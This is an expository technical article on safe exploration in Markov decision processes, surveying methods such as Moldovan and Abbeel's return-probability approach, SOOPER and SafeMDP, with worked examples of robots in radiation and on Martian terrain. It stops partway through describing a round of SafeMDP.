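# Safe exploration in Markov decision processes with unknown safety features

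## The problem and the concepts it uses

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an environment while avoiding its harmful parts, without knowing in advance which parts are harmful. The problem belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from the outcomes of their own actions, and to robotics, where the usual examples are rovers on steep ground, underwater vehicles in strong currents and inspection robots near radiation. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns which actions are bad by trying them. This is fine in a board game, where the agent can lose and play again, but a rover that rolls down a crater wall cannot try again.

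*Situated Decision-Making in Uncertain Environments* (Budd, 2025) simulates a robot that has to survey a 20-by-20-metre room in a nuclear plant, in a thesis chapter that is a joint article with Alex Stephens and colleagues. The robot starts with the floor plan but no map of the radiation, and its sensor gives a noisy reading of the level only where the robot stands. Exposure falls with the square of the distance to a source, so a source of strength 2,000 produces a level of about 220 at three metres, 500 at two metres and 2,000 at one metre. The limit in the simulation is 1,000. A single one-metre step can therefore take the robot from half the limit to twice the limit, and the robot cannot tell from a reading of 500 alone whether its next step will do so.

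The robot must take measurements to learn what is dangerous, but measuring in the wrong place causes an accident. More generally, according to *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a review of the field, a learning algorithm "must select inputs with unpredictable consequences in order to learn about them". Random exploration is the extreme case. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that an agent that explores at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label the state undesirable.

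### States, actions and safety features

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). Budd's version consists of a finite set S of states, a starting state s₀, a set A of actions, a transition function T and a cost function c. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′, and c(s, a) is the time, energy or other resource the action uses. Many authors maximise a reward instead of minimising a cost; the two are interchangeable. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the reactor room, the states are one-metre cells of floor and the actions are moves to neighbouring cells. The transitions are deterministic if every move succeeds and random if the wheels sometimes skid.

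A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state. When the agent knows all five parts of the MDP, standard algorithms compute a best policy before the robot moves, so the robot doesn't need to explore.

Exploration is necessary here because of a safety feature, a measurable property f(s) of each state, such as radiation, steepness or water current, that determines whether the state is safe. The simplest safety function compares the feature with a threshold h, so that a state is safe when f(s) ≤ h. Some authors reverse the sign and require the feature to stay above the threshold, which makes no substantive difference. The rule can also be more complicated. In Budd's underwater experiments, a current is dangerous only if it runs fast enough towards a neighbouring cell where the water is too shallow.

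### Getting there, and getting back

A state well below the safety limit may still be impossible to reach safely, or may trap the agent once it enters. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) therefore require two further properties of any state the agent enters. Reachability means that a path through safe states leads to it. Returnability means that a path through safe states leads from it back to the states the agent already knows to be safe. The path back may take many steps. The agent finds it by starting with the set of known safe states and repeatedly adding every safe state from which one move leads into the set, until there are no more to add.

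*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives the example of a skier who avoids a slope into a valley with no lift, even if nothing in the valley is dangerous. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) uses the term "safe islands" for regions that an agent can enter safely but not leave safely. An agent stuck on one stays safe but learns nothing more. When moves have random outcomes, returnability can be defined in more than one way. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a guaranteed way back, while Moldovan and Abbeel accept a way back that works with a probability fixed in advance.

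Planning a single trip of this kind is a reach-avoid problem, with a goal set G and a forbidden set F. A run succeeds if it reaches a state in G without entering F on the way. Budd uses a version that also considers cost. It selects the policy with the lowest expected cost among those with the highest probability of success. A route that succeeds with probability 0.99 and takes thirty minutes is therefore preferred to one that succeeds with probability 0.97 and takes ten.

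In ordinary planning, the agent knows the set F. In the reactor room, F consists of the cells above the limit, and the robot does not know which cells those are. It has to plan with an estimate of F, and the rest of the theory is largely about which estimates the robot can trust.

### Why a safe start and a regular feature are both necessary

Suppose the robot begins with no information. Whatever cell it chooses first is above the limit in some possible room, and the robot has no data to rule that room out, so no first choice is guaranteed to be safe. The same problem can arise even when the unknown is small and simple. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) treats a simple control problem with only two unknown numbers, and no first action is safe for every value they might have.

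The remedy is a safe seed, a set of states that the agent knows to be safe before it starts. For Turchetta and colleagues, a single state is enough, provided some action leads from it back to itself. *DOPE* (2021), which deals with unknown transitions, instead assumes a complete policy that is known to be safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) assumes a set of plausible models of the environment and at least one policy that is safe under all of them.

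To explore safely beyond the seed, the robot must also assume some regularity in the feature, meaning that the value at one place is related to the values nearby. If radiation could jump arbitrarily from one cell to the next, any readings taken inside the seed would be consistent with a room that is deadly everywhere else, and no amount of measuring there would justify stepping outside.

The plainest such assumption is Lipschitz continuity, a limit L on how fast the feature can change with distance:

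|f(s) − f(s′)| ≤ L · d(s, s′)

Suppose L is 200 per metre, the limit is 1,000, and the robot's readings show that the level where it stands is at most 450. Every point within 2.75 metres is then safe, because the level can rise by at most 550 over that distance. The robot can walk to the edge of the certified area, take measurements there, and certify more points. The guarantee in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) assumes a safe seed, a known L, and a condition on the noise in the readings.

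The safety guarantee now depends on L being high enough, but an L that high may keep the agent from leaving its seed. With L at 200, a reading of 500 two metres from the source described above would certify that the level one metre closer is at most 700, when it is actually 2,000. An L of 1,500 would cover that step, but a reading of 500 would then certify only the next 33 centimetres as safe, so a robot that moves in one-metre steps could not move at all.

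Regularity can also be based on analogies between situations instead of physical distance, as in the work of Roderick and colleagues. In their example, a tightrope walker practises on a rope a few feet above the ground and can apply what they learn to a high rope, because both ropes respond to each movement in the same way. Either form of the assumption lets the agent learn about a dangerous place from experience elsewhere.

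### Limits on the total, on ever failing, and on every step

"The robot must be safe" can mean several quite different things. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common formulations, three of which cover most of what matters here.

An expected-total constraint requires the total safety cost of a run to stay within a budget ξ on average: E[c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + …] ≤ ξ. From here on, c is a safety cost such as radiation dose, not time or energy. A joint chance constraint limits the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in the run. An every-step constraint requires c(s, a) to stay within a limit at each step, with probability 1.

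A made-up example shows how much a limit on the expected total dose differs from a limit on the probability of ever receiving a damaging dose. A robot has to cross a room. Each step in an ordinary cell gives a dose of 0.05, a step in the one hot cell gives 0.9, and a dose above 0.5 in any one step damages the electronics. The expected total dose must not exceed 2, and the probability of ever exceeding 0.5 in one step must not exceed 10%. The direct route takes ten steps, one of them through the hot cell. The close route takes twelve steps and passes beside the hot cell, with a 5% chance that the robot skids into it for one step. The wide route takes sixteen steps and stays clear of the hot cell.

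| Route | Expected total dose (budget 2) | Probability of ever exceeding 0.5 (at most 10%) | Every step within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.35, passes | 100%, fails | fails |
| Close | 0.64, passes | 5%, passes | fails |
| Wide | 0.80, passes | 0%, passes | passes |

The direct route satisfies the expected-total constraint but destroys the robot every time. Tightening the budget does not solve the problem. With a budget of 0.7, the constraint would allow the close route and reject the wide one, which is the only route that never endangers the robot. This is because the wide route's sixteen small doses add up to more than the expected total for the close route, which has twelve small doses and a 5% chance of a large one.

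The trouble arises partly because the total mixes harmless doses with harmful ones. If the cost is instead 1 for a step in an unsafe state and 0 for any other step, the expected total is the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one. A limit on the expected number therefore guarantees the same limit on the probability of ever failing, as Wachi and colleagues prove in relating the formulations. This can be stricter than necessary. A robot with a 5% chance of sliding into an unsafe area and staying there for ten steps has an expected count of 0.5, ten times its probability of failing.

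An algorithm may guarantee that each step is safe with high probability, which sounds like an every-step constraint but is much weaker. If each step is safe with probability 99.9% and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand steps is about 63%. Roderick and colleagues warn that over an unlimited run such an agent is certain to take a dangerous action eventually. They instead require a probability of at least 1 − δ that the entire run contains no dangerous action, however long it lasts. Murali and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same form. An every-step constraint usually takes this form when the safety feature is unknown, with a single δ covering the chance that the agent's estimates are wrong.

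Constraints also differ in whether they apply during learning or only after it. Wachi and colleagues find that algorithms built on cumulative costs usually aim for safety only once learning has converged, while those built on every-step limits typically respect them during learning too. But Vignola and colleagues keep the expected total cost within budget in every learning episode, even with unknown transitions. Because this total is an average over the randomness of the episode, a single run can still exceed the budget. Controlling the average seems reasonable when harm is gradual, such as wear on a motor. It is not enough when one violation can wreck the machine, which is why Murali and colleagues reject guarantees in expectation for their rover. Wachi and colleagues note that stricter constraints lower the reward; in the example, they add six steps.

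### Predicting the feature where nobody has measured it

A Lipschitz constant gives a hard bound and no opinion about what is likely within it. Most of the work on unknown safety features therefore uses a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions that gives a predicted value and an uncertainty at every unvisited point. Its main ingredient is the kernel k(s, s′), which says how strongly the values at two points are correlated. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel

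k(s, s′) = v · exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

where d is the distance between the points, v is the prior variance (how uncertain the value is before any measurement) and ℓ is the lengthscale, the distance over which the correlation fades.

Suppose the agent has measured some points and collected the readings in a list y, each with noise of variance σ². Let K be the table of kernel values between the measured points, I the identity matrix, and k(s) the list of kernel values between those points and a new point s. If the prior mean is zero, the GP's updated prediction at s, called the posterior, is a normal distribution with

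mean μ(s) = k(s)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(s, s) − k(s)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(s)

The mean is a weighted sum of the readings, in which readings near s generally count for more. The variance is its prior value minus an amount that depends on how well the measured points cover s.

With one measurement, the matrices are single numbers and the calculation can be done by hand. This example uses a prior variance of 1 and a lengthscale of 2 metres, as Budd does for the reactor room, and a noise variance of 0.01. At distance d from the measurement, the mean is k·y/1.01 and the variance is 1 − k²/1.01. One metre away, k = exp(−1/8) ≈ 0.882, so k² ≈ 0.779, the variance is 1 − 0.771 = 0.229, and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Four metres away, k is only 0.135 and the standard deviation is 0.99, almost the same as its value of 1 before the measurement.

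To see how this leads to a decision, suppose 0 is the level expected in advance, 1 is the safety limit, and the robot measures −1, a comfortably low value.

| Distance from the measurement | Predicted level | Standard deviation | Probability of being below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −0.99 | 0.10 | over 99.99% |
| 1 m | −0.87 | 0.48 | over 99.99% |
| 2 m | −0.60 | 0.80 | 97.8% |
| 4 m | −0.13 | 0.99 | 87.4% |
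| no measurement | 0 | 1.00 | 84.1% |

Budd's robot may enter a cell only if the probability that the cell is safe is at least 99%. By that standard, it can enter a cell one metre away but not a cell two metres away. The best guess for both cells is well below the limit, but the guess for the farther cell is too uncertain.

The variance formula does not include the reading y, so the agent can calculate before it moves how much a measurement would reduce its uncertainty, and use this to choose where to go next. Measuring the same spot again does little to reduce uncertainty elsewhere. Even a noiseless reading would leave a standard deviation of 0.47 one metre away, compared with 0.48 after the noisy one, because nearly all of that uncertainty is about how the radiation changes over that metre. The robot therefore has to move to learn much more about the cell two away.

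The lengthscale plays the same role here as L did before. If it is halved to one metre, the standard deviation one metre from the measurement rises from 0.48 to 0.80. The GP's prediction for the neighbouring cell is then the same as its earlier prediction for the cell two metres away, so the robot stays where it is.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and four places for the unknown

The robot's uncertainty about an unvisited cell is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge and data can reduce it. The 5% chance of a skid is aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the outcome that remains even when the odds are known exactly. Budd adds that the line between the two is often a modelling choice. For example, skids may look random but become predictable once someone maps the oil on the floor.

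Confusing an agent's ignorance with randomness in its environment leads to bad decisions. Budd gives an example in which an action leads always to state A or always to state B, the agent does not know which, and the large reward lies beyond B. An agent that models its ignorance as a fair coin toss will go back and try again whenever it lands in A, because it expects an even chance of reaching B next time. If the action always leads to A, the agent keeps trying forever and earns nothing, even though the first attempt was enough to show where the action leads. The same distinction matters when interpreting a stated probability of safety, which may account for random events such as wheels skidding, errors in estimates such as the radiation level, or both. The guarantee of Murali and colleagues assumes that moves are deterministic, so its allowance δ covers only estimation errors caused by noisy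 readings.

Formulations of safe exploration differ most in which part of the model is unknown to the agent. In Moldovan and Abbeel's formulation, the agent is unsure where its actions lead and risks reaching a state it cannot return from. Turchetta and colleagues assume the transitions are known and use a separate, unknown safety function, which their algorithm SafeMDP learns with a GP as the agent moves. This works for a hazard like radiation, which can damage a robot without changing its course, but not for an ocean current, which also affects where the vehicle ends up. Budd handles such hazards by making the unknown value part of the state, so that it can affect movement and cost as well as safety. Finally, the unknown can be in the labels, which are true-or-false statements such as "radiation is high here". Linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time, combines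 these labels into tasks. For example, an agent told to visit two rooms in order and avoid high radiation may understand the task without knowing which places have high radiation.

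## Keeping a way back when the transitions are unknown

The first methods for safe exploration let an agent start without knowing where its actions lead, but each required some other knowledge instead.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, which first appeared in 2005, assume a known set Φ of error states, such as the pressures at which a chemical plant explodes. The risk of a policy π from state s is the probability of ever entering that set:

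ρ(s) = P(s_t ∈ Φ for some t | s₀ = s)

The agent seeks the highest reward it can earn while keeping its risk below a chosen threshold. It maximises a weighted sum of reward and risk, starting with no weight on reward and increasing that weight until the risk reaches the threshold. In a small grid world with a 21% chance of slipping, a policy that ignored risk put two of the 25 ordinary states over the threshold, while the learned policy put none over. The method needs no model of the transitions, but the agent learns the risk from episodes that end in error states, which is acceptable in a simulator.

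In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) wanted to run learning algorithms on industrial plants, where exploration is unsafe. They call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a threshold, and a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition from there. In their gas-turbine simulation, more fuel means more power, but a damaging hum in the combustion chamber grows at every step while the fuel setting is above 0.5. With fuel at 0.9 and humming at 3, the reward is about 2.9, well above the threshold of −1. The state is still supercritical, because a fatal transition will follow within three steps even if the controller cuts the fuel as fast as it can.

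The current reward is therefore a poor guide to safety. Before each action, Hans and colleagues' agent estimates the lowest reward it would receive if it took the action and then handed control to a backup policy, which steers back to familiar, safe states. It learns this estimate from data as it explores. The backup policy can be the plant's existing controller or one learned from a teacher's example. Both versions explored much of the turbine's safe region without a fatal transition, although the version whose backup was learned from only 324 recorded transitions covered less. The method doesn't need a list of bad states in advance, but the reward has to reveal harm, and exploration has to begin in a safe state.

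The backup policy matters even more in PI-SRL, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent first imitates a safe but mediocre controller and stores the states it visits and the actions taken there. It then adds random noise to those actions to look for better ones. Whenever it strays too far from every stored state, the original controller takes over. In a car-parking simulation, an agent with very little noise had no collisions but hardly improved. With a hundred times as much noise, it earned the highest reward but averaged 78.8 collisions in 500 attempts. A controller that is safe under one set of transitions may not be safe under another. In a test where the steering became three times as noisy after the imitation phase, the car collided repeatedly even with no exploration noise.

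### Getting home with a stated probability

Moldovan and Abbeel's agent starts with a home state and a belief about where its actions might lead. It may explore only while the probability that it can return home is high enough. This method requires neither a list of error states nor a ready-made controller.

Most exploration algorithms favour places the agent has rarely visited. R-max, for example, adds a large bonus to any transition the agent doesn't know well. The efficiency guarantees of these algorithms usually assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can recover from every mistake. This assumption fails for a skier in a valley without a lift and for a robot helicopter that has crashed, because neither can get back to its earlier states.

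The belief β is a probability distribution over complete transition models. For a rover, β might assign probabilities to the possible heights of the ground, which determine which moves succeed. Moldovan and Abbeel allow the uncertainty at different states to be correlated and argue that safe exploration usually needs this. Like the regularity of a safety feature, the correlation lets the rover learn about a slope before driving onto it.

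To define safety, they imagine that the agent follows an outbound policy until an operator recalls it at a random time T, when it switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is safe at level α if there is a return policy for which

E[P(the agent gets home from S_T)] ≥ α

Here S_T is the agent's state at the recall, and the expectation is over the belief, the random outcomes of moves and the recall time. (Moldovan and Abbeel write δ instead of α, but δ more often stands for a probability of failure.) The recall comes at each step with probability 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.999 the agent takes about a thousand steps on average before the recall.

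Moldovan and Abbeel give counter-examples to three simpler definitions of safety. One of these labels each state and action as safe or unsafe, which fails because safety depends on the whole policy. A move with a small chance of ending in a trap may be acceptable once, but an agent that repeats it forever is certain to be trapped.

The definition requires a single return policy that works with high enough probability across the agent's whole belief. Requiring only that some way back exists would not be enough, because the agent could be sure there is a way home without knowing which path to take. In the paper's counter-example, the way back starts with either the upper or the lower path, with equal probability.

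Planning with an average of the possible transition models can also underestimate the risk of getting stuck. If a move works either always or never, with equal probability, then under the averaged model the agent will get home eventually, when it actually has a 50% chance of being stuck for good. Budd's agent that keeps repeating a useless action makes the same mistake.

### An approximation that errs on the safe side

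Deciding whether any policy meets the definition is NP-hard in general. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning 3SAT, a standard logic problem, into a map. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three conditions on true-or-false variables. The problem is to decide whether some choice of values makes at least one condition true in every clause. On the map, the way home passes through a group of three states for each clause, and the agent can move on from a state only if its condition is true. The agent, which does not know the values, has some chance of getting home exactly when the formula has a solution. A general method for finding safe policies would therefore also solve 3SAT, which has no known efficient algorithm.

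Their approximation goes back to the average model but adds a penalty for what the averaging hides. For action a in state s, the penalty is

σ(s, a) = Σ_s′ E[min(0, P(s, a, s′) − p(s, a, s′))]

where P is the uncertain transition probability and p is its average under the belief. The penalty is zero if the agent knows exactly what the action does. For a move that works always with probability q and otherwise never, it is −2q(1 − q), which is largest when q is one half. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the chance of return calculated from the average model with these penalties is never higher than the true chance under the belief. A policy that passes the test is therefore safe at level α. Some safe policies fail it, so the agent may explore less than it could.

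The agent then plans in two stages. It first finds the best return policy by solving an ordinary MDP with a reward of 1 for reaching home and the penalties along the way. This gives a value v(s) for every state, a lower bound on the chance of getting home from there. It then chooses the outbound policy that maximises

E[Σ γᵗ (r(s_t, a_t) + ξ(s_t, a_t))]

subject to

E[Σ γᵗ ((1 − γ) v(s_t) + γ σ(s_t, a_t))] ≥ α

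where r is the ordinary reward and ξ is the exploration bonus. The factor γᵗ(1 − γ) is the probability that the recall comes at step t, so the constraint averages v over the possible recall times and subtracts a penalty for uncertain moves on the way out.

Both stages can be written as linear programs whose variables are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The best outbound policy often chooses randomly between actions, which made the agent wander in practice, so Moldovan and Abbeel have the agent take the safest action the policy might choose. After each move, the agent updates its belief and solves both programs again.

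In the algorithm as listed, the current state also becomes the new home at every replanning. The level α therefore applies to each plan separately, and the risk can add up over a mission, as it does with per-step guarantees. A level of 0.98 does not guarantee a 98% chance of getting back to the original base.

### Stepped grids and a Martian crater

In the first experiment, each square of a grid has a height from 1 to 5, and every height is equally likely. The agent can descend any number of levels at once but can climb only one at a time. When it enters a square, it sees the heights of the neighbouring squares.

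In one of these grids, moving east leaves a way back for four of the five possible heights of an unseen square, so the true chance of return is 0.8. The agent makes the move only if α is 0.6 or lower, because the penalty doubles the estimated chance of failure from 0.2 to 0.4. In another grid, the agent at first does not move south-east because it has found no way back. After exploring elsewhere, it finds one and makes the move.

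On randomly generated grids, the agent uncovered a larger share of the map with the safety constraint than without it. Ordinary explorers kept falling into pits, which ended their exploration.

The second experiment simulates a rover on a real stretch of Mars, two kilometres by one, divided into 5,000 cells of 20 by 20 metres. The rover can descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. It begins with a rough height map from satellite images and measures the height of each cell more accurately as it gets closer. Moldovan and Abbeel score each run of 15,000 steps by how much the rover reduces the entropy, or uncertainty, of the height map.

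| Required safety level α | Reduction in map entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the constraint to the plain average model, without the penalties, did as badly even at a level of 0.98. A level of 1.0 was impossible on this terrain. The table covers a single piece of terrain and does not show how often a rover operating at 0.70 would strand itself, so it is limited evidence for the more permissive levels, even though their results look attractive.

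At 5.9 seconds of planning per step, 15,000 steps take about a day of computing. Turchetta and colleagues call the approach computationally demanding even for small state spaces, and their own algorithm reduces the computation by checking safety separately from the ability to return. Whether the planning time matters depends on the machine. The Mars rover that Moldovan and Abbeel had in mind takes about 15 minutes to cover 20 metres, so it could easily wait six seconds for each step, but a drone could not.

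### Why this finds traps but not hazards

Moldovan and Abbeel's rover avoids steep drops only because it cannot climb back up. In their model, a place is dangerous only to the extent that it reduces the chance of getting home. In the reactor room, a robot can drive into a cell with twice the permitted radiation and drive out again with its wheels working but its electronics damaged. By this definition the trip was safe, because the robot could have returned at any point.

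Some hazards do fit the definition. If radiation above the limit disabled the robot at once, the cell would be a trap, and the belief could include the chance that it is one. But the modeller would have to work out how each radiation reading changes that chance, because the formulation has no safety function to do this. The formulation would still not account for harm that leaves the robot mobile. Moldovan and Abbeel mention that their method can also limit the probability of leaving a safe set of states and actions, but someone has to define that set beforehand. Turchetta and colleagues keep the requirement of a way back and add a safety constraint that the agent has to learn.

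### Recent methods that learn the dynamics

More recent work extends safe learning of unknown transitions to continuous systems such as vehicles, and usually changes what counts as a way back. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) considers systems such as a drone in gusty wind. The learner is given a safe region and a reset region, from which some mechanism can return the system to its starting conditions. It must learn how the system responds to a control, which here means a steering plan for a whole run.

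At the start, the learner needs at least one control that is likely enough to keep the system in the safe region and to finish in the reset region. The dynamics must also be smooth, with a known bound on their irregularity. Among the controls it can certify, the learner repeatedly runs the one whose result is most uncertain and uses the data to improve its estimates for similar controls. It certifies a new control only when cautious estimates of the safety and reset probabilities both exceed their thresholds.

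Brogat-Motte and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every control the learner tries meets both thresholds, and that the learner reaches a chosen accuracy after a finite number of controls. But the safety threshold applies to each moment separately, so with a threshold of 90% the chance of leaving the safe region at some point during a run can be well above 10%. The bounds also require a great deal of data. For sufficiently smooth systems, halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on the number of controls by eight and the number of runs per control by about 500.

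The test used one simulated vehicle moving in a square, with strong disturbances around one point. After 1,000 rounds with both thresholds at 90%, the mean squared error of the predicted safety probabilities, measured over randomly chosen controls, was 0.70. Without thresholds it was 0.002. An error of 0.70 is huge for a probability, but much of it probably comes from underestimating safety, because the estimate falls towards zero for controls unlike any the learner has tried. Strict thresholds keep the learner safe partly by limiting which controls it tries, so it learns very little about most of them.

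In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) return to the backup policy and prove a guarantee for it. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that keeps the expected total safety cost within budget under every transition model the agent initially considers plausible. This policy can come from a simulator or recorded data. The theory also assumes smooth dynamics with known bounds.

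During a run, the agent adds the cost it has already incurred to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the next action and then following the cautious policy. Suppose the budget is 10 and, ignoring discounting, the agent has used 6. If the estimate for its next action is 3.5, the total is 9.5 and it can go ahead. If that action costs 0.5 and the estimate for the one after it is 3.8, the total is 10.3, so the cautious policy takes over. The earlier estimate of 3.5 already included the expected cost of following the cautious policy from this point.

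The agent does its riskier experimenting inside a learned model of the environment. A simulated run ends whenever the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would go on to earn. It therefore learns to avoid the takeover when it can safely earn more. A bonus for uncertain states and actions encourages it to collect data that will make later estimates less pessimistic.

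Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within its limit in every episode. They also prove that the average shortfall in reward, compared with the best safe policy, shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows. SOOPER stayed within its cost limits on five simulated tasks in which the cautious policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics, and on a task with camera images as input. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout training in five repetitions.

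The race-car result is much closer to practice than the Mars simulation, but it addresses a different problem. SOOPER limits only the expected total cost. The car is also reset after every episode, so it does not have to get back on its own. Wendl and colleagues leave open the problem of learning from one continuous run without resets, which is what a rover on Mars would have to do.

### One unknown move

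The smallest useful example of Moldovan and Abbeel's problem has three states. A rover starts on the rim of a crater, with a ledge below it and the crater floor below the ledge. It can always drive between the rim and the ledge in either direction and roll down from the ledge to the floor. The only unknown is the climb from the floor to the ledge, which works either every time or never. Under the rover's belief, the climb works with probability 0.8, and the required safety level is 0.9.

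If the recall comes while the rover is on the floor, its true chance of getting home is 0.8, so it should not go down and wait there. The average model gives the wrong answer because it treats each attempt as an independent 80% chance, which would make a rover that keeps trying certain to get out eventually.

With the penalty, each attempt to climb costs 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The ledge has a value of 1, because the rover can certainly get home from there, so the value v of the floor satisfies

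v = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × v − 0.32

which gives v = 0.6. The rover stays up on the ledge.

From there it can photograph the slope. Suppose that its image analysis is right 90% of the time, whether or not the climb works. Bayes' rule then gives the new probabilities:

| What the rover has seen | Probability that the climb works | Value of the floor with the penalty | Value on the average model |
|---|---|---|---|
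| Nothing yet | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1 |
| The slope looks climbable | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1 |
| The slope looks too steep | 0.31 | 0 | 1 |

The value in the last row is 0 because the penalty outweighs the chance of success, so the best return policy on the penalised model is not to try. If the slope looks climbable, the value is 0.95, which is above the required 0.9, so the rover can go down. There is still about a 3% chance that the slope is not climbable, and the rover will find out when it first tries to climb back.

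## A safety function separate from the transition model: SafeMDP

Turchetta and colleagues assume that every action in every state has one certain outcome, which the agent knows in advance. The only unknown is a safety feature f(s), which must be at least a threshold h in every state the agent visits. The agent can take noisy readings of the feature in its current state. Its task is to find as much of the safe region as it can without entering an unsafe state, with no reward to collect or destination to reach.

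The reactor room fits this description well because the robot has the floor plan and radiation does not affect how it moves. The safety feature can be defined as 1,000 minus the radiation level, with a threshold of 0. A cell with twice the permitted radiation then has a value of −1,000, and the robot must stay out even though it could drive in and out again.

Some hazards fit SafeMDP only if they are described differently. Moldovan and Abbeel treat climbing a slope that is too steep as a move that fails, so the unknown height of the ground makes the transitions uncertain. In SafeMDP, the same climb always succeeds in the transition model but breaks the safety rule. The rover plans as if Mars were flat and it could drive anywhere, and all uncertainty about the terrain goes into the safety feature. Attempting such a climb therefore counts as an accident, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's rover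 stays where it is when a climb fails.

### Why the way back becomes a graph search

When the transitions are unknown, the agent does not know how to return to its starting state, so Moldovan and Abbeel's method needs a belief over transition models and must solve linear programs after every move.

When the transitions are known, the environment is a fixed graph with a node for each state and an arrow for each move. The unknown feature only determines which states the agent may use. The agent keeps a list of states it has certified as safe and, ignoring all others, checks whether a path leads from a given certified state back to familiar states. The answer is yes or no, with no probabilities involved. The agent can check all certified states at once by working backwards from the familiar ones, and it needs to check each arrow only once. A grid the size of Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars map, with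 5,000 cells and four moves per cell, has about 20,000 arrows, which an ordinary computer can check in a fraction of a second.

Deterministic transitions also remove two difficulties that Moldovan and Abbeel raised. A move that is safe once is safe every time, so the agent can label states and actions as safe or unsafe. And because a SafeMDP agent only counts return paths through states it has already certified as safe, it always knows a way back, not merely that one exists.

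Turchetta and colleagues claim similar guarantees about getting back "at a vastly reduced computational cost". They report no running times, which one reviewer criticised, but the claim is plausible because a graph search is much simpler than a linear program with thousands of variables. Two reviewers also objected that the experiments do not include Moldovan and Abbeel's method. Unlike SafeMDP, that method can handle moves with random outcomes and lets the rover's operator accept a 90% chance of return.

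### The largest region an agent could certify

Turchetta and colleagues first ask how much of the environment any algorithm could explore safely. Given a set X of states that the agent can already visit, three set operations describe where it can go next.

The agent can certify a state as safe if some state in X has a high enough feature value and is close enough. Its readings are noisy, so it never knows a value exactly, and the definition allows for an error ε:

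Safe_ε(X) = X together with every s for which f(s′) − ε − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h for some s′ in X

Here L is the Lipschitz constant. The agent must also be able to get to the new state in one move:

Reach(X) = X together with every s to which some action leads from a state in X

Finally, it must be able to get back to X by way of some set Y of safe states. The one-move version is

Return(Y, X) = X together with every s in Y from which some action leads to a state in X

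Repeating this operation adds states two moves from X, then three, and so on. In a finite environment it stops adding states after at most as many rounds as there are states. Call the final result Return\*(Y, X). The states the agent may visit next are those that pass all three tests:

R_ε(X) = Safe_ε(X) ∩ Reach(X) ∩ Return\*(Safe_ε(X), X)

The set Y in the return test is everything the agent can certify from X, including states it has never visited. This matters when the way out and the way back are different. Suppose a rover can slide down a bank but has to come back up by a ramp, which it can reach only from the foot of the bank. If the rover can certify the ramp from the top of the bank, it can slide down. If Y included only visited states, the rover could never slide down, because it would have to visit the ramp first.

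After exploring R_ε(X), the agent can use what it learned there to go further. Applying R_ε repeatedly to the safe seed S₀ eventually produces a set that no longer grows, R\*_ε(S₀). Turchetta and colleagues compare their algorithm with this set, which they describe as the set that any algorithm could at best classify as safe.

That description applies when the agent relies only on the Lipschitz assumption to infer which states are safe. The set can exclude states that are safe, easy to reach and easy to leave. Suppose two neighbouring cells are one metre apart, with feature values of 0.9 and 0.8, a threshold of 0 and an L of 1 per metre. Both cells are safe, but even a perfect reading of 0.9 in one guarantees only a value of at least −0.1 in the other, so an agent that can enter only one of the cells can never certify the other from it. Complete exploration here means finding every state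 that the assumptions allow the agent to certify, which may not include every safe state.

### One round of the algorithm

Turchetta and colleagues adapted SafeMDP from a method for safe Bayesian optimisation, which searches for a machine's best settings without trying dangerous ones. Berkenkamp, Krause and Angela Schoellig had already used that method to tune a quadrotor's controller. An engineer tuning a controller can jump from any setting to any other, but a rover has to drive from place to place, so SafeMDP also requires reachability and returnability.

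The agent starts with the map of moves, a GP for the safety feature, the threshold h, the constant L and the seed S₀. In each round t it first works out a range of plausible values for the feature in every state:

μ(s) ± √β_t · σ(s)

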